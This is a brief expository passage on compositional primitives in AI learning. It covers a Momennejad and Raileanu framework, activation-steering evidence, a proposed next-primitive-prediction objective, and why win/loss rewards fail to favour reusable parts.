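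The framework also offers a way to judge discoveries without a human. A discovery is interesting if it expands the closure, either by adding a useful primitive or by letting old ones combine in new ways. But a closure can be infinite and still trivial, like the endless tree of sums in the previous section. Momennejad and Raileanu try to avoid this by requiring the parts to work across very different kinds of environment, so someone still has to decide which environments count.

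There is some evidence that language models contain units of this kind. Researchers have found that adding certain directions to a model's internal activity reliably makes it perform a particular operation. This doesn't show that a small set of such operations is enough for general intelligence. Momennejad and Raileanu propose a training objective, next primitive prediction, that would encourage models to learn reusable operations and solve new problems by recombining them. They think self-play could then help models discover more primitives.

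Rewarding only wins and losses would not encourage an agent to learn reusable parts. In the game of claiming numbers that add up to 15, a player who adds the numbers earns the same reward as one who looks for lines in a magic square. To favour reusable parts, an objective would have to depend on how the agent finds its moves, or on how it performs in other tasks where only one of the two methods works.
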